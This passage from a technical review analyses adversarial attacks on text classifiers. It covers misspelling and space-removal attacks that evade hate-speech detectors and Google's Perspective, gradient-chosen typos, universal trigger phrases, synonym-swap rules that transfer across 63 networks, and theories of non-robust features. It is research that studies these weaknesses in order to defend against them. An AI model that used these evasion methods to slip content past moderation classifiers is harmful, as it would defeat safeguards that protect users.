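(The paper reports the "love" attack separately, with slightly different clean scores for four of the word models.)

The "love" attack broke every word model because removing the spaces turns a tweet into one long unknown word. The label then depends entirely on how the model treats the unknown token. The attacker adds "love", a familiar word that suggests the tweet isn't hateful, in case the model treats that token as a sign of hate. Removing the spaces was nearly always enough by itself. Adding "love" did almost nothing against the character models either, probably because a single word makes little difference to a long Wikipedia comment.

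The same attack worked on Perspective, Google's commercial toxicity scorer. Nine insulting sentences that had scored between 0.88 and 0.99 scored at most 0.37 after the attack.

Character models also allow a simple defence against spacing attacks, which is to delete the spaces from all training and test texts. With this change, the two character models scored 0.72 to 0.74 under both spacing attacks.

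### What the seven classifiers say about architecture

The two character models share their features and training data, and differ only in that one is a neural network. This makes almost no difference to their scores, which are within 0.05 of each other under every attack. The network does slightly worse on misspellings and slightly better on appended words.

Training data makes a large difference to how vulnerable a model is. When Gröndahl and colleagues appended common words, the CNN+GRU's score fell from 0.76 to 0.64 when trained on T2, but from 0.69 to 0.18 when trained on T3. The same attack barely affected the word-based logistic regression, which they also attribute to its training data. Most of the non-hateful tweets in T1 are offensive, so ordinary English words are poor evidence that a tweet is non-hateful.

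Two networks trained on the same data can also differ a lot. After the same words were appended on T2, the CNN+GRU scored 0.64, while the LSTM fell from 0.70 to 0.27. But the LSTM did better against typos (0.40 to 0.27) and digits (0.19 to 0.09) in Gröndahl and colleagues' table, which contradicts their conclusion that the CNN+GRU resisted all attacks better. The two networks differ in more than architecture, because the CNN+GRU started from word embeddings pretrained on news and the LSTM's started out random.

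A more serious flaw in the comparison between characters and words is that Gröndahl and colleagues attacked character models trained only on Wikipedia and word models trained only on Twitter. The Wikipedia comments average 84 words and the tweets about 20, so the character models had more evidence left when an attack altered part of the text. Gröndahl and colleagues also trained four of the designs on each of four datasets, and all four were about equally accurate on unaltered text. Attacking those retrained models would have separated the effect of reading characters or words from the effect of the dataset. The collapse after removing spaces would almost certainly occur on any dataset because of how word models handle unknown words, but the character models' advantage on typos is less certain to hold.

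### The same network with different inputs

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) removed this flaw by training the same bidirectional LSTM design on the same film reviews with three kinds of input. They also fine-tuned BERT, which uses word pieces. The attacker could swap, drop, add or replace one or two letters, but only in words of at least four letters and never the first or last letter. For one-letter attacks, Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted edit until one worked.

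| Model | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits | Success rate, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 26% |
| LSTM, words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 30% |
| LSTM, characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 54% |
| BERT, word pieces | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 49% |

(The success rates are calculated from the accuracies.)

The character model was twice as easy to fool as the word model, which reverses the order Gröndahl and colleagues found. Its lower accuracy on unaltered text may explain part of the gap, but BERT was the most accurate of the four models and nearly as easy to fool as the character model.

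Pruthi and colleagues explain the result by counting the attacker's options. Adding one letter somewhere inside "superb" can produce 126 different strings. A word model receives the unknown token for practically all of them, so once one has failed, there is no point in trying the rest. A character model receives 126 different inputs, and the attacker needs only one that works. They call this property sensitivity, and define it as the average over sentences of

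(number of distinct inputs the classifier receives) / (number of permitted edits).

High sensitivity helps only an attacker who searches for damaging edits. The typos in the hate speech study were random, and a random typo usually leaves a character model with plenty of usable evidence. This probably explains most of the disagreement between the two studies.

Two results with DeepWordBug fit the same explanation. This attack searches for the most important words but does little searching for the best way to misspell them. As described earlier, it did less damage to a character-level network than to an LSTM. *Char2Subword* (2020) used it on a multilingual BERT that classifies sentiment in Spanish and English. The standard model's accuracy fell by 16.8 points, compared with 12.4 for a version that builds its subword embeddings from characters.

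Pruthi and colleagues also changed the input without changing the classifier. They placed a small recurrent network in front of BERT to predict the intended word behind each misspelling. When the network had no prediction, it passed on a neutral word such as "a", which left the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from. BERT's accuracy after one edit rose from 45.8% to 75.0%, while its clean accuracy fell by two points. This is good evidence that much of the weakness to misspellings comes from the input, although the added network was trained on artificial misspellings and so added some knowledge.

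### When a typo looks like another word

A character model may also mistake a misspelled word for a different one. In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues attacked a character-level news-topic classifier with convolutional and recurrent layers. They used its gradients to choose which letters to change, and flipped the label on 98% of the stories it had classified correctly. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%).

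A character model computes an embedding for any string, even one that isn't a word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "talk" to "taln", the words with the most similar embeddings were "tall", "tale", "tales" and "talent". When they changed "local" to "loral", the closest word was "moral". An unknown token only removes a word's evidence, but a well-chosen typo in a character model can replace it with evidence from another word.

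### Byte-level models

More recent models can do without a learned vocabulary and read single characters or bytes, the numbers computers use to store text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models with the same architecture, initial weights and sources of training text but different tokenizers, including the byte-level tokenizer of an earlier model called ByT5. They tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions that native speakers had altered with realistic errors, and measured the share of its accuracy each model lost.

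| Type of change | Byte-level model | Average of all 14 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 4% | 11% | 4% |
| Typos, scanning and spacing errors, English | 14% | 15% | 10% |
| All types, five languages | 22% | 24% | 17% |

Reading bytes helped with ordinary spelling errors but otherwise gave only a small advantage. The best model overall used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 tokens that looks ahead before splitting the text. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it does well because it gives the same word more consistent tokens. Model size made only a modest difference, as models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer lost 26% of their accuracy with 300 million weights and 22% with 7 billion.

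Tao and colleagues found a clearer advantage for characters. They fine-tuned four pretrained models in the same way to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, then replaced 10% of the characters at random. CANINE, which takes characters as input, kept 70% of its performance on unaltered text, while three subword models kept between 49% and 55%. When they deleted 10% of the words instead, all four models kept 85% to 90%. CANINE was also pretrained differently from the other three, so tokenization may not explain the whole gap.

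Their other results suggest that tokenization explains much of the variation between subword models too. Across nine models with different tokenizers, the standard deviation of performance under character noise was 14.2% of the mean. Within two groups of models that share a tokenizer, it was 5.6% and 8.6%. Under word deletion, it was only 2.2% across all nine models, even though they come from four model families.

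Neither group of researchers searched for the edit that would do the most damage to each model. The ranking of word and character models reversed between random typos and typos chosen by search, so a byte-level model that performs well on ordinary errors could still be easy to attack. Running Pruthi and colleagues' attack on the 14 matched models, after adapting them to classification, would test this.

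### Ready-made embeddings

Many classifiers use ready-made embeddings from a large corpus, which ought to help with words that are rare in the labelled data. But Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, found that they can also make a classifier easier to fool. (This is not the team behind TextBugger.)

A universal adversarial text is a short string, here three words, that changes the labels of many different texts when an attacker puts it in front of them. If t is the string and ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants, the search looks for

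the t that minimises the average of loss(f(t ⊕ x), ỹ) over texts x,

where ⊕ means joining two texts. Li and colleagues combined three architectures with four kinds of embedding and kept the ready-made embeddings fixed during training. The table shows how often the strongest standard version of the attack produced the wrong label it was aiming for.

| Dataset | Architecture | No ready-made embeddings | GloVe | FastText | BERT |
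|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | LSTM | 53% | 43% | 85% | 43% |
| SST-2 | Convolutional | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| SST-2 | Self-attention | 43% | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| Yelp | LSTM | 55% | 81% | 58% | 16% |
| Yelp | Convolutional | 100% | 91% | 100% | 24% |
| Yelp | Self-attention | 15% | 97% | 98% | 10% |
| AG News | LSTM | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| AG News | Convolutional | 100% | 88% | 100% | 4% |
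| AG News | Self-attention | 2% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

On Yelp, the self-attention network looked far more robust than the other two, but adding GloVe embeddings raised the attack success rate against it from 15% to 97%. Its apparent advantage therefore depended on the embeddings as much as on attention. GloVe made no such difference on AG News.

BERT's embeddings nearly always lowered the attacks' success rate compared with GloVe's, but they also change the architecture. They come from the last layer of a full transformer, so a convolutional network that uses them is built on many layers of attention.

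Differences in success rate may partly reflect differences in clean accuracy, because the rate includes texts that a model would have mislabelled without the trigger. Some triggers also change what the text means. Li and colleagues tried to exclude words that express sentiment, but their Yelp triggers include "Horrible" and "inedible", and a favourable review that opens with "Horrible" is no longer clearly favourable.

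The number of dimensions in the embeddings might matter as well as their values. In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) trained ten LSTMs on IMDB with word embeddings of 100 to 1,100 dimensions. They edited reviews to fool each network, using an attack modelled on TextFooler, which left it with 22% to 33% accuracy. The other nine networks were 68% to 86% accurate on the same edited reviews. They conclude that an attack works well only against models with the same embedding dimension as the one it was made for.

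The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because no two networks had the same dimension. The dimension matched only when the victim was the network the attacker had queried while choosing the edits. A separately trained network with the same dimension might have resisted the edits as well as the others did.

The results for each network under its own attack are more informative. The success rate on IMDB varied between 65% and 77% with no clear trend, while on tweets it fell from 28% with 100 dimensions to 18% with 1,100. Dimension may therefore have a modest effect on some data, but that effect is much smaller than the effect of replacing the embeddings.

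### Is tokenization part of the architecture?

The complete classifier computes f(T(x)), where x is the input text, T is the tokenizer and f is everything after it. Since T is part of the form of that function, one could reasonably count it as part of the architecture.

Tokenization and architecture are also hard to separate completely in neural networks. Every token needs an embedding, so a larger vocabulary means more weights. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) compares versions of one 24-layer network that range from 0.98 to 1.60 billion weights only because their tokenizers differ. Some newer models learn during training where to divide a sequence of bytes. Altıntaş and colleagues left these out because their tokenization and architecture can't vary independently.

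For most classifiers, tokenization is better treated as a separate cause of vulnerability. The tokenizer is usually fixed before training, and a subword vocabulary is partly a product of data, because it comes from counting strings in a corpus. Engineers can give the same LSTM either words or characters, and feed the same word counts to a logistic regression or a random forest. Most importantly, the choice of units affects neural and non-neural models alike. When Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces from text, a word-based logistic regression failed just as badly as a word-based LSTM, and a character-based perceptron held up as well as a character-based logistic regression.

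Embeddings depend on both the architecture and the data. The architecture sets their dimension, and their values are weights learned from the training text.

Architecture explains little of the vulnerability to typos and spacing if tokenization is counted separately. The two character models, one neural and one not, differ by at most 0.05 in F1, and neither word-based network on T2 is consistently safer than the other. If tokenization is counted as part of architecture, the effect is large, because it then includes the gap between 26% and 54% in Pruthi and colleagues' comparison and the gap between 0.00 and more than 0.5 after spaces are removed. But that effect is not specific to neural models, since a linear classifier gains or loses in the same way when it switches between words and characters.

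Whether a model reads words or characters matters much less for synonym attacks, because most replacements are ordinary words that any tokenizer can handle. When Tao and colleagues replaced words with synonyms at random, the spread between their nine models was 3.3%, less than a quarter of the spread under character noise. Tokenization therefore can't explain why changing "moving" to "stirring" fools a classifier.

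## Why do texts that fool one model often fool another?

When the word "stirring" flips a model's label for a film review, the cause could be an accident of that model's weights. A second model, trained separately, would have no reason to fail on the same edited review, so if it does, something the two models share is a likely cause. Researchers call this shared failure transfer. Experimenters can use it to separate the possible causes by choosing what the two models have in common. If a text made to fool a convolutional network also fools an LSTM trained on the same reviews, the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation.

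A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one, because most attacks stop as soon as the label flips, leaving the text only just on the wrong side of the victim's boundary. Suppose the edits bring the victim's margin to −0.01. A second model with almost the same weaknesses might have a margin of −0.03 or +0.02 on that text, so the attack could fail nearly half the time even though both models are vulnerable for the same reason.

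### Sixty-three networks

In 2020, Yuan and colleagues measured the transfer of adversarial texts between 63 neural text classifiers. Few other studies have followed, and *SEP-Attack* still called the subject underexplored in 2026.

The study used 63 models. Sixty were LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs with one, two or four layers, and convolutional networks with one, two, four or six, each built in six versions. Four versions took words as input and started from either random embeddings or pretrained ones from GloVe, word2vec or fastText. Another took characters, and the last took both words and characters, with embeddings from ELMo, a pretrained recurrent network. The other three models were BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

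All 63 models were trained on the same texts, either short film reviews (MR) or news stories (AG News). Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset with PWWS, which replaces one word at a time, and GA, a genetic algorithm. Both take their synonyms from WordNet. From the successful attacks on each model, they picked 500 edited texts at random and tested the other models on them. The transfer rate is the share of these texts that another model also mislabels.

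Some models are easier to fool than others wherever the texts come from, so raw transfer rates can mislead. In Yuan and colleagues' example, texts made against model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time, which suggests that C has more in common with A. But suppose texts made against a retrained copy of A, identical except for its random starting weights, fool A 90% of the time, and the same figure for B is 60%. Moving from a copy to C then costs 20 points for A and only 10 for B. The rate from a retrained copy is the base rate, and the quantity of interest is

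loss = (base rate of the target) − (transfer rate from the other model).

For example, texts made against a retrained copy of a one-layer convolutional network with fastText embeddings fooled the original network 69% of the time. Texts made against a bidirectional LSTM with the same embeddings and depth fooled it 40% of the time, so changing the architecture lowered the rate by 29 percentage points. The table shows the average drop when two models differ in only one respect.

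| What differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, GA | MR, PWWS | MR, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 0.286 | 0.030 | 0.285 | 0.049 |
| Architecture | 0.197 | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.021 |
| Embedding | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.114 | 0.015 |
| Capacity (number of layers) | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

The order is the same in all four columns. Under PWWS, transfer drops by 15 to 20 points when the architecture changes, so some of the weaknesses the attack finds are specific to one design. The much smaller drops under GA are harder to interpret, because the difference would be small whether the edited texts fool almost any model or seldom fool even a retrained copy.

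It is surprising that tokenization comes first, because neither attack misspells anything. The likely reason is that some WordNet synonyms are very rare. For one news story, Yuan and colleagues measured how much each possible replacement for "Storage" damaged each model's prediction. Within each word model, "entrepot", "storehouse" and "repositing" did exactly the same damage, almost certainly because none was in the model's vocabulary and each was replaced by the unknown token. The character models mostly responded differently to each. A synonym attack on a word model can therefore work much like a misspelling, and that effect won't transfer to a model that reads characters.

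### Transfer to and from BERT

The next table shows the raw transfer rates on AG News under PWWS, averaged over all models of each kind. The BERT row and column also include RoBERTa and ALBERT.

| Made against | Tested on LSTM | Tested on bidirectional LSTM | Tested on convolutional | Tested on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45% | 39% | 35% | 19% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 39% | 42% | 34% | 18% |
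| Convolutional | 34% | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| BERT | 36% | 35% | 35% | 40% |

Texts made against the BERT models fool LSTMs about as often as texts made against convolutional networks do. Texts made against LSTMs fool the BERT models only half as often. Even the transfer rate of 17% to 19% may overstate the effect of the edits, because it includes texts that the second model would have mislabelled without them.

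Yuan and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how many words each model relies on. In a story about Hewlett-Packard's earnings, most models relied mainly on three words, "Storage", "servers" and "HP", while the BERT models used more of the text. An attacker can fool an LSTM by changing a few keywords, but this leaves plenty of evidence for BERT to use. To fool BERT, the attacker has to change more of the text, probably including the keywords the LSTM relies on. On this account, BERT has the same weaknesses as the other networks, but to a lesser degree. As in the earlier comparisons, attention, pretraining or word pieces could explain the difference.

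### Rules that fool every network

Yuan and colleagues next looked for edits that would fool as many models as possible. They attacked the average score of a small group of networks and used a second genetic algorithm to choose the group. Using more than six networks brought little further benefit.

From a group of six they then derived general rules of the form "if the correct label is z, replace w with u". The strength of a rule is

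h(z, w → u) = average of [drop in the score of z + total rise in the scores of the other labels],

where the average runs over the training texts with label z that contain w. To attack a new text, one applies the strongest rules first until 30% of the words have changed. This takes no queries to the victim at all.

On average, the rules fooled the 63 models 69.0% of the time on AG News and 87.7% of the time on MR. PWWS, which runs a new search for each text and model, fooled them 69.1% and 92.0% of the time. The rules also produced some texts that fooled all 63 models. One is a news story about NASA's funding in which the only edit replaces "cut" with "contract" in a phrase about cutting the agency's budget. Other edits are less faithful to the original, such as "Chairman Bush" for "President Bush" and "Nortel Web" for "Nortel Networks".

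The same procedure worked on another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. There the rules fooled three networks from outside the pool 68% to 74% of the time, about as often as TextFooler did.

Every model in the pool is a neural network. There is no naive Bayes, logistic regression or decision tree among the 63, so the experiment can't show directly whether the same texts would fool those too. But Yuan and colleagues also derived a second set of rules without using any network. These come from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

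PMI(w, z) = log [p(w, z) / (p(w) · p(z))].

(Their printed formula omits the logarithm, but the values they list fit a logarithm to base 2.) With two labels, + and −, the strength of a rule for positive reviews is

h = [PMI(w, +) − PMI(u, +)] + [PMI(u, −) − PMI(w, −)].

The terms for w add up to log [p(w | +) / p(w | −)], which is the weight β_w that naive Bayes gives to the word. The terms for u add up to −β_u, so

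h = β_w − β_u.

This is how far the swap would lower a naive Bayes classifier's score, except that the two methods differ in how they treat words that never occur with one of the labels. So on film reviews, the rules are in effect an attack on a naive Bayes classifier, and testing them on neural networks measures how well the attack transfers from a linear model to neural ones.

| Victim | AG News, rules from six networks | AG News, rules from word counts | MR, rules from six networks | MR, rules from word counts |
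|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models | 69.0% | 39.6% | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| LSTM | 75.9% | 45.1% | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Convolutional network | 75.1% | 39.7% | 89.1% | 84.3% |
| BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 58.3% | 45.1% |

On film reviews, word counts predict most of what fools the networks. For example, one rule found with the six networks changes "toilet" to "bathroom" in negative reviews. In the training data, "toilet" occurs only in negative reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones, presumably by chance.

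The word counts do much worse on AG News, where the gap is 29 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute this gap to the context of each word and to characteristics of neural networks. Part of it could come from weighing each word separately, which also distinguished naive Bayes from logistic regression in the spam tests. Testing rules derived from a logistic regression would show how much of the gap is due to neural networks.

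The success rates for both sets of rules are probably too high, because changing up to 30% of the words will sometimes change the correct label. The comparison also has no baseline of random synonyms, some of which would flip labels too.

### The theory of non-robust features

If models with different architectures rely on the same fragile patterns, those patterns may simply be good evidence. Ilyas and colleagues developed this idea into a theory of adversarial images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

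average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted edit:

average of [min over x′ in N(x) of y · f(x′)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary text but not on text that an attacker has changed. The "toilet" rule is an example. Let f be +1 if a review contains "bathroom", −1 if it contains "toilet" and 0 otherwise, ignoring the scaling. In the training reviews, y · f(x) is 1 whenever either word occurs, so the feature is useful. An attacker who is allowed to swap the two words can change every 1 to −1. Standard training doesn't distinguish robust from non-robust features, because it rewards any feature that predicts the label.

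To show that image networks really use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. They gave each training image a new target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to another one.
3. They changed the pixels very slightly, until the network assigned the image to its target class.
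4. They stored the image with the target class as its label. A picture that people would still call a dog might now have the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network on these images only, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network was 63.3% accurate with random targets and 43.7% accurate with the fixed rule, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. The fixed-rule result is more striking because a network that learned from the visible shapes would call every dog a frog and do worse than guessing. To do better, it has to learn from the tiny changes, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of frogs.

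If the patterns belong to the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones, so an attack that reverses them will work on all of those networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the relabelled images. The first network's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the relabelled images. The sample was small, and all five architectures were image networks.

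They also built a dataset meant to contain only robust features, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, argue from this that no part of the standard set-up, such as the type of network, leads to vulnerability on every dataset. But they don't blame the data alone, and allow that only certain architectures may be able to learn some non-robust features.

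### Objections to the theory

The second network could also have learned from robust features. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the tiny changes contain faint traces of them, which could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 points of accuracy in the random-target version. Engstrom and colleagues reply that these traces can't explain the accuracy in the fixed-rule version, where robust features point to the wrong class.

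Another objection was that the second network merely copies the first one's behaviour. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is close to their own view. If a network links green backgrounds with frogs and labels some green pictures "frog", a second network can learn the link from those labels. The link helps on new photographs only if real frogs tend to appear against green backgrounds.

A more serious difficulty is that some adversarial images don't use any pattern in the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made images that fool one network but not ten others with the same architecture. The search minimised

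loss(f(x′), target class) + average over i of loss(f_i(x′), correct class),

where f is the victim and the f_i are the ten other networks. The images fooled the victim 98.6% of the time, but fooled a newly trained network into the same error only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images from a standard attack. They also contained little for another network to learn from. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.5%, well below chance. It had learned from the visible shapes.

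Nakkiran also invented a task with no fragile patterns. Each image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A linear classifier can solve this task and withstand pixel changes of up to 0.9. When Nakkiran trained a deep network until it fitted even the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 made it fail almost every time. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the training data.

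So adversarial vulnerability doesn't require non-robust features, at least in images. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and point out that it supports their account of transfer, because the images that use no pattern in the data are also the ones that don't transfer.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how common each type is. They retrained the victim network four times from different random weights and measured how much an attack on the original changed the copies' average output. On their scale, 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the difference between real images of the two classes. They call an adversarial image a bug if its score is close to 0.

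| Largest change to each pixel (out of 255) | Scores below 0.01 | Scores below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Weak attacks mostly exploit chance features of one network's weights, while stronger ones exploit something that all copies of the network share. The measure uses the size of the change as well as the label, so it partly avoids the problem of attacks that stop at the decision boundary.

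Transfer between retrained copies of a model can rule out bad luck in the starting weights as the cause of a weakness, but it can't show that the data are responsible. The copies also share their architecture and training method, and a weakness caused by either would produce a high transfer score too. Crawford and colleagues nevertheless treat whatever the copies share as a feature of the data.

Training on the dataset of robust features also protects a network less than it first seemed to. When Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the dataset, a network trained on it kept 42.2% accuracy against pixel changes of 3 out of 255, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training. Against changes of 8, it kept only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They found that non-robust features had come back, which suggests that a dataset doesn't fully determine which features a network learns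 from it.

### From pixels to words

The definitions apply unchanged to text, since N(x) can be a set of permitted word swaps instead of a set of slightly altered images. Much of the evidence is harder to apply to text, because the attacks above change thousands of pixels by tiny amounts along a gradient.

Non-robust features are also easier to understand in text than in images, where they look like noise. In a film review, "superb" is a non-robust feature because an attacker can replace it, but any reader would count it as evidence that the review is positive. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) similarly proposes that non-robust features in images are often small parts of larger, meaningful patterns and not just artifacts of a dataset.

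Text attacks can also exploit accidents of one model's weights. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, 31% of the texts that fooled one convolutional network failed to fool a retrained copy. The share that relied on such accidents is probably lower, because some of those texts will have only just crossed the first network's decision boundary.

Nobody appears to have published a text version of the experiment with relabelled images. The closest work on text, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022), starts from the theory. It adds a layer after BERT that limits how much information can pass through, assuming that this will filter out non-robust features. On texts altered by TextFooler, accuracy was 37.1% with the layer and 2.7% without it, but this doesn't show that the improvement came from removing non-robust features.

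A text version of this experiment would be easy to run with random labels. The experimenter would pick a random label for each training review, swap synonyms until a classifier gives that label, and train a new classifier on the edited reviews and their new labels. The unedited words would no longer predict the label, so the new classifier could learn only from the edits. The experiment would almost certainly succeed for a word-count classifier, because the attack adds words with negative weights to the reviews it relabels as negative, and the new classifier would also give those words negative weights.

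The fixed rule would be a poor test for text, because an attack leaves most words unchanged. If every positive review were relabeled as negative, the words of praise left after the attack would all appear under the negative label, and the new classifier would probably learn mostly from them.

The rules that Yuan and colleagues derived from word counts are arguably better evidence for the theory in text than the image experiment is. The image experiment needs a trained network to find the fragile patterns, while the rules start from patterns in the training data, reverse them, and fool most of the networks on film reviews.

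### Shared data or shared training?

All 63 networks learned from the same texts, but they also shared a training method, which could equally cause the shared failures.

There is good evidence from image models that the training method matters. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from unlabeled images: matching altered versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They trained networks on images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned.

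Their measure divides the resulting accuracy by the accuracy after training on normal images, and takes the worst result among the four methods. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial images also transferred well between three architectures trained with supervision, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method and not real features of the data. The claim that they aren't real features goes too far, because the relabelling experiment shows that they predict the label, which is how Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature. Other training methods may simply not favour learning them. But Li and colleagues' results show that data alone can't explain transfer, because the training method helps determine which patterns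 in the data a network uses.

Text classifiers show hints of the same effect. Adversarial texts made against LSTMs and convolutional networks transfer poorly to BERT, which has a different training history, though BERT also differs from them in other ways. The models with ELMo embeddings provide better evidence. Texts made against one of them fooled the others 68% of the time on average, the highest rate for any type of input, even though the group includes recurrent and convolutional networks of different depths. Models that share a pretrained component seem to share weaknesses too. A single model can also have the same weaknesses on different datasets. *FlipJev* (2026) reports that text which changed one model's answers on one dataset also changed, on average, 18% of its answers on other datasets with different questions.

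A network may be sensitive to small changes in its input even without training. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, tested an untrained image network with random weights, which had 8.6% accuracy on ten classes. Small changes to the images could raise its accuracy to 99.6% or lower it to zero. This sensitivity can't come from patterns in the data, because the network hadn't learned any. But it doesn't explain transfer, since there is no obvious reason why two networks with different random weights should be sensitive to the same changes.

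The same texts may also fool different networks because of how features overlap inside them. In artificial tasks, Stevinson and colleagues found that transfer rose from 5% to 98% as two networks came to arrange their features in the same way, and that networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* also proposes that overlap explains transfer. Overlap may well contribute to transfer between networks, but it can't explain why word counts predict what fools them, because a word count has no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

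Transfer also doesn't seem to depend on a shared training method. Attacks based on the weights of a Naive Bayes model fooled an LSTM 87% of the time on film reviews, even though Naive Bayes computes its weights from word counts and never adjusts them to reduce an error. The two models have almost nothing in common except their training texts.

A bias towards simple features is harder to rule out. Several researchers have argued that networks tend to learn the simplest patterns that predict the label, and in text the simplest pattern is a single word. The rules from Yuan and colleagues ignore context, and their success suggests that LSTMs and convolutional networks, which could use word order, often rely on much the same evidence as a word-count model. Naive Bayes can use only word counts, so the success of the word-count rules fits this explanation.

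But such a bias would not produce vulnerability by itself. It would make different models rely on the same words only if those words predicted the label in the texts they all learned from. The data would then determine which swaps succeed, and the bias would explain why the same swaps fool such different models.

Training the same networks on two independent collections of film reviews could separate the two. Accidental patterns, such as the one behind "toilet" and "bathroom", should differ between the collections, so attacks that rely on them should stop transferring. Attacks that remove real praise should still transfer.

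## Which properties of the training data make a classifier easier to fool?

Some attacks succeed because of accidental patterns in the training data, like the one behind "toilet" and "bathroom". Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) worked out in *Competency Problems* how such patterns get into a dataset and how to find them.

They start from a very strict standard. In what they call a competency problem, no single feature gives any information about the label. With two equally common classes, this means

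p(y | x_i) = 1/2 for every feature x_i,

where a feature is usually the presence of a word. They reason that a competent reader knows that even "amazing" can appear in a negative review, after "not" or as sarcasm, and therefore judges the word in context. Any word that detectably departs from the standard counts as an artifact. This is much broader than the usual meaning, which covers only correlations that come from how people collected the data.

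### How bias gets into a dataset

Gardner and colleagues model bias as selective rejection. Imagine someone who writes reviews for a dataset and starts with no bias at all. Whenever a review that comes to mind contains word i and is negative, the writer discards it with probability r_i and thinks of another. All the positive reviews with the word survive, but only a share 1 − r_i of the negative ones do, so

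p(positive | word i) = (1/2) / [1/2 + (1 − r_i)/2] = 1 / (2 − r_i).

If the writer never discards a review, the result is 50%. If the writer discards a third of the negative ones, it is 60%. The number of reviews doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them in the same way won't remove the bias. (Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people really write like this, only that the outcome is similar.)

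More data does make the bias easier to detect. The test they use is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect without bias. Suppose 60% of the texts with some word are positive, when we expected 50%. With 100 occurrences, z = 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. With 400 occurrences, z = 0.1 / 0.025 = 4. Since z grows with the square root of n, even a tiny bias will pass any threshold once the dataset is large enough.

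Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They tested 28,000 words, so chance alone would push hundreds of them past z = 2. They corrected for this by raising the threshold to about 5, which the 60% word above would reach after roughly 600 occurrences.

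A very large number of words passed, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", which correlate with the neutral label, and "there" and "near", which correlate with entailment. Earlier studies had ranked words by PMI, which misses common words that correlate only slightly with a label.

### Detectable is not the same as exploitable

The test measures how certain we can be that a word is biased, but an attacker cares about how much weight the classifier gives the word. The table compares the two. It uses naive Bayes weights with a standard correction for rare words (adding one to each count) and assumes classes of equal size. The last row is the invented case from earlier, where "stirring" appeared in four training reviews, all negative.

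| Word | Occurrences | Share with the favoured label | Size of z | Size of naive Bayes weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly positive word | 100 | 60% | 2 | 0.4 |
| The same word, more data | 400 | 60% | 4 | 0.4 |
| "Stirring" | 4 | 100% | 2 | 1.6 |

Quadrupling the data doubles z and leaves the weight unchanged. The test would never flag "stirring", although "stirring" has four times the weight of the slightly positive word.

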